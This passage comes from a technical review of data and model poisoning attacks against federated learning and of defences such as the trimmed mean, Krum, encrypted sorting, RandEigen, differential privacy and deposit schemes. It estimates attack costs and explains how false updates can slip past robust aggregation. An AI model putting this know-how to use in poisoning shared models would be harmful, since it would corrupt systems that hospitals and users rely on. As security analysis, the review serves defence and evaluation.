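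The smallest share of compromised devices they tested was 5%, well above the 1% they consider realistic for Gboard. At 5%, the attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 4 points, and the compromised devices cost $17,000. The same share of a million devices would cost $5 million at these prices, which are assumptions rather than market data. The experiment also favoured the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum because the server was given the exact number of compromised devices in each round.

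### What later studies changed

*BadSampler* (2024) repeats the criticism that earlier studies assumed unrealistic numbers of sites, proportions of compromised sites and levels of attacker knowledge. It tests its own attack within ranges taken from production systems. *XFED* drops the assumption that compromised devices cooperate. Each device creates its false update without contacting the others, so the attacker lacks the pooled estimate of the honest mean that several earlier attacks rely on.

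In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-implemented published attacks for images, text and tables under more practical conditions. They conclude that idealised tests often overstate the danger. The attacks' success became less stable and varied more between datasets, and several attacks that had seemed consistently strong lost their effect or clearly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Reduced accuracy is a weakness in a backdoor attack, which is supposed to go unnoticed, but it is the aim of an attack that degrades the model. The study used plain averaging, so its results apply to an undefended server and do not rank the robust rules.

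One of their objections is that some attacks compute the false update from the honest ones, as in *Fall of Empires*. On real devices, the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest device and might then miss the server's deadline.

Two of their calculations make attacks look harder than they are. In the first, the server samples ten of 100 sites, and the attacker wants a 99% chance that at least four of the ten are false. They calculate that 71 of the 100 sites must be false, though drawing without replacement gives 69. Few attacks need such certainty. An attacker with only 20 false sites can wait for a round in which they make up at least half the sample, which is likely to happen at some point in 100 rounds.

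In the second, the server samples a tenth of the sites each round, so the chance that a particular false site can attack in five consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If 20 of 100 sites are false, however, the sample includes at least one of them in 90% of rounds, and the chance of this happening five rounds in a row is about 61%.

### When the server cannot read the updates

Updates can reveal private data. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) cites work that reconstructed training images and their labels from shared gradients. Secure aggregation prevents the server from doing this by showing it only the sum of the updates.

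For example, suppose three sites hold the values 2, 3 and 7, and a server needs their sum. The first two sites agree on a secret number, 50, which the first adds to its value and the second subtracts. The second and third do the same with 20. The server receives 52, −27 and −13, which add up to 12 and reveal nothing else about the sites' values. If the third site replaces its 7 with 7,000, the sum becomes 7,005, and the server can't tell which site is responsible because the secret numbers hide the false value too.

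The geometric median still works under secure aggregation, but the trimmed mean and Krum need to compare individual updates.

Some systems avoid sorting. *PRoVeFL* describes ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL as having each site show cryptographically that its hidden update stays within a fixed bound, such as a maximum length. Mozaffari and colleagues tested length limits on CIFAR-10 with 10% fake devices. The attack reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 52.5% with a tight limit and from 83.7% to 25.7% with one four times as loose. Honest updates became shorter as the model converged, while false ones stayed at the limit, so in the last quarter of training each false update was longer and had more influence than an honest one. Without an attack, accuracy was almost 5 points lower with the tight limit than with the looser one.

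### Sorting encrypted numbers

PRoVeFL can sort hidden updates, so it supports the trimmed mean. It uses two or more servers and a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers.

1. The servers create a common public key, but each keeps its own part of the secret key, so they can decrypt a number only if all of them cooperate. They also create a random multiplier r that none of them knows.
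2. Each site multiplies its update by r in encrypted form and splits the result among the servers.
3. To compare sites i and j on one parameter, a server subtracts one encrypted value from the other. The servers then decrypt the result together, which gives r(uᵢ − uⱼ).
4. The sign shows which value is larger. The server swaps the two encrypted values if they are in the wrong order, and continues with other pairs until it has sorted the list.
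5. It drops the f values at each end and averages the rest.

Privacy requires at least one honest server, because the servers can decrypt everything if they all collude. The honest server also checks the others' calculations against commitments that the sites publish, and withholds its part of the key if a check fails. Because every server must cooperate, one that breaks down or refuses can stop training.

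Sorting is the expensive part. For a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers, PRoVeFL reports the following communication costs in gigabytes.

| Sites | Length check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 2.26 | 13.03 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 5.92 | 26.18 |

The trimmed mean needs far fewer comparisons than there are pairs of sites, because the servers use a fixed sorting scheme in which the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log²n, whereas Krum compares every pair. Doubling the sites from 100 to 200 quadruples the number of pairs, so Krum's figure for 200 sites should be about 52, not 26. The paper does not explain the difference. The system's claimed speeds, up to 10 times faster than ELSA and up to 100 times faster than Prio, another system, come from a simple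 bound on the updates and do not apply to sorting.

These requirements are modest for ten hospitals with a small model. A large language model has at least 10,000 times as many parameters, so the trimmed mean for ten sites would need about 600 gigabytes if the requirements grow in proportion.

### What the order gives away

To sort the values, PRoVeFL's servers must learn each site's rank on every parameter. A curious server could group sites by these ranks alone, as MANDERA does, and find out which hospitals have similar patients.

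The servers also learn how large the gaps are relative to each other. Suppose three sites hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the multiplier r is 1,000. The servers see gaps of 300 and 400. They cannot tell that the first gap is 0.3, but they know that the second is a third larger. PRoVeFL acknowledges among its limitations that the multiplier preserves order, signs and ratios. It argues in its privacy proof that each decrypted number looks random, which may hold for one number alone. But the same r multiplies all of them, so their ratios are not random.

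A server that colludes with a site can learn more. If the server sees r times a value that the site knows, it can divide by that value to find r and then unmask the other sites' numbers. PRoVeFL therefore adds a random amount to every masked number, too small to change the order. This hides the exact value of r but not its approximate size. Suppose r is 1,000,000 and the smallest gap that the servers must detect is 0.01. The added amount must then stay below 5,000. If a colluding site has a value of 0.5, its masked number is between 500,000 and 505,000, and dividing by 0.5 gives r to within 1%. The server can then estimate the other sites' values to about the same precision.

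*RankFL* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted gradients with a two-party protocol. It uses Paillier encryption, which lets a party add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The comparisons build a tree that stores the order, and the server filters updates by which quarter of the sorted list they fall in. If the tree stays balanced, placing one of 200 values takes about eight comparisons instead of 199. Protocols of this kind generally protect the numbers only as long as the two parties don't pool what they know. An extended version adds cryptographic proofs so that a party cannot falsify the ranking unnoticed. Chang and colleagues report 3% higher accuracy under attack than the best earlier defences. As in PRoVeFL, the encryption hides the values, but the tree still contains their order.

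### What a server can do if it reads the updates

Hiding updates also rules out some of the strongest defences, or at least makes them much harder to run. One example is the defence in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025), in which the server reads every update. "Secure" in the title means that the error has a proven limit. The server must be honest and keep its random choices secret, but the attacker may know everything else.

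The RandEigen rule finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes updates that lie far out along it, and repeats this until the variation settles. An attack that shifts the mean noticeably must also increase the variance in some direction. For example, if 5% of the updates lie ten standard deviations from the others in one direction, the variance in that direction is almost six times its normal value.

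The resulting guarantee is much tighter for large models. Suppose honest updates have a million independent entries, each with standard deviation σ. Their total variance is a million times σ², so a limit based on total variance allows an error on the order of 1,000σ. RandEigen's limit depends on the largest variance in any single direction, which is only σ² here, so the error it allows is a constant multiple of σ. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median all have limits of the weaker kind.

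Earlier rules with the stronger guarantee were too slow for neural networks because their running time grew at least with the square of the number of parameters. RandEigen's running time grows roughly in proportion to that number. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it was about 15 times faster than the earlier method with 1,000 parameters and over 300 times faster with more than 8,000. It countered all ten attacks they tried and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

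The theorem requires that fewer than one in twelve updates be false, so it covers a single dishonest site only if there are at least 13 sites. In the experiments, the rule still worked with 20% false updates. Lee and colleagues point out that some attacks may do harm without shifting the average much in any round, and that their guarantee doesn't cover those.

### Why privacy noise interferes with sorting

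Even with encryption, someone can still draw conclusions about a site from the finished model. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that one site's participation can change the probability of any outcome by at most roughly a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy but requires more noise.

Nayak combined such noise with the trimmed mean. Twenty simulated sites trained a classifier on 9,600 artificial records, with another 2,400 kept for testing. The records were made to resemble fraud detection or clinical risk scoring, and about 70% belonged to one class. Each site limited the length of its update to 3 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to every entry. Five of the sites reversed their updates and doubled them. The server dropped the highest 30% and the lowest 30% of the values for each entry.

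| Method | Attack | Accuracy | F1 on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | No | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with noise | Yes | 0.651 | 0.119 |
| Plain mean | Yes | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Plain mean with noise | Yes | 0.663 | 0.024 |

With added noise, the trimmed mean was less accurate than always giving the more common answer, which would be right about 70% of the time. The trimmed mean still found more of the rarer cases than the plain mean did.

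The noise was large compared with the updates. For a model with 25 parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of 0.6 × √25 = 3, which equals the maximum length allowed for a site's update. The problem is worse for larger models because the noise vector gets longer as the number of parameters grows, while the limit on the update stays the same.

Noise harms the trimmed mean because the rule can only remove false values that stand out. Suppose honest sites hold values between 0.9 and 1.1 and a false site sends −2. Without noise, the false value is the lowest and the server drops it. If honest sites add noise with a standard deviation of 3, about one in six of them reports a value below −2, so the server may drop several honest values and keep the false one. Noise also weakens the robustness guarantees, because the squared error they allow is proportional to the variance of the honest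 updates, which the noise increases. Sites shorten their updates and add noise themselves before sending, so a dishonest site can skip both steps and choose any value within the wider range.

Nayak's experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from this interaction, because noise also harms training when every site is honest, and the results include no run with noise but no attackers. With the plain mean, noise lowered accuracy by only 0.014, but under attack that model already found almost none of the rarer cases, so noise could do little further harm.

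The privacy gained was also smaller than it appears. Nayak's formula gives an ε of about 9.3 if each site takes part in a twentieth of the rounds, but in the published algorithm all 20 sites take part in every round. The formula then gives about 186, which is practically no guarantee. A meaningful guarantee would need much more noise, and in a further test the trimmed mean's advantage over the plain mean shrank as the noise increased.

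The experiment also shows that a weak attack can make the plain mean look more robust than it is. If the sites' original updates are similar and a share δ of the sites reverse and double theirs, the average is 1 − 3δ times the honest one. It points in the right direction while δ is below one third, and Nayak found that the plain mean performed well when δ was below about 20%. At 35%, the factor is −0.05, so the average update moves the model in the wrong direction, and accuracy fell to 0.32.

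This evidence all comes from one small study with artificial data and a single attack. But the reason noise makes sorting less reliable is general, and resembles the way local differential privacy magnifies the effect of false answers.

### Which defences the available software includes

Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms and simulators for federated learning from companies and universities. All offer federated averaging, and three also list robust rules. IBM FL has Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the simulator Flower have Krum and Bulyan. The list shows no security guarantee for the other eleven, including Google's and Microsoft's. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to complicated implementation, heavy computation and the need for extra infrastructure. Their list does not cover NVIDIA FLARE, another framework.

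Seven of the 14 offer secure aggregation, including IBM FL and Flower. These two also supply Krum, but an operator can't necessarily combine it with secure aggregation, because Krum has to compare individual updates.

A system may also supply a rule that its operators don't use. Mozaffari and colleagues state that federated applications in practice use only averaging, and cite descriptions of IBM's and Apple's systems. Their claim is compatible with the list if operators leave IBM's Krum option switched off.

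### Federations that anyone can join

An open federation has no list of approved members, so an attacker can enter as many fake sites as it can pay for. In *AuditFL*, Balla and Lalis (2026) propose requiring a deposit from participants. A site locks its deposit to reserve a place in the round, trains, stores its update where others can retrieve it, and records an identifier for the update on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A coordinator then checks and scores the updates, combines them and pays rewards.

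One possible score is the improvement that an update brings on the coordinator's own validation data, multiplied by a capped measure of the site's sample size. If the improvement is negative, the score is zero. Site j then receives the share

sⱼ^γ / Σ sᵤ^γ

of the round's reward, where s is the score and γ lies between 1 and 2. With scores of 0.02 and 0.01, the better site gets two thirds of the money if γ = 1 and four fifths if γ = 2.

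The deposit deters sites that reserve a place and send nothing usable. It does little against a carefully made false update, because a site gets its deposit back for any retrievable update in the right format, even one that earns no reward. An attacker therefore needs enough money for many deposits in one round, plus fees, and can reuse most of it in the next. Whether honest sites form a majority depends on the size of the deposit and the attacker's budget. The main protection is the scoring, which has the same weaknesses as other methods that rely on a server's own data. Balla and Lalis state that AuditFL is not a complete defence against poisoning and needs robust aggregation alongside it.

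Tests of a prototype used MNIST with up to 200 sites, 12 rounds and a blockchain running locally. With 200 sites, the system needed 5,026 transactions and stored 145 megabytes of models outside the blockchain. Dropouts, invalid updates and missing files changed final accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The tests don't show how the system handles well-formed malicious updates or models much larger than a digit classifier.

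Storing the updates does let an auditor retrieve them after a failure, repeat the coordinator's calculation and look for the update that caused the damage. This is impossible under secure aggregation, because the server has no individual updates to examine. The two approaches conflict because anyone who can retrieve the updates can also search them for private data.

### What a record without attacks can show

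If a federation has no known attack, it probably has not suffered one that reduced its model to guessing, because users would have noticed. Smaller losses are much harder to detect. In the experiment with 3,400 devices, compromising 5% of them lowered the accuracy of the model trained with the trimmed mean from 87.5% to 83.5%. The researchers could measure the drop because they had also trained the model without attackers. An operator would see only the 83.5% and could easily attribute it to difficult data.
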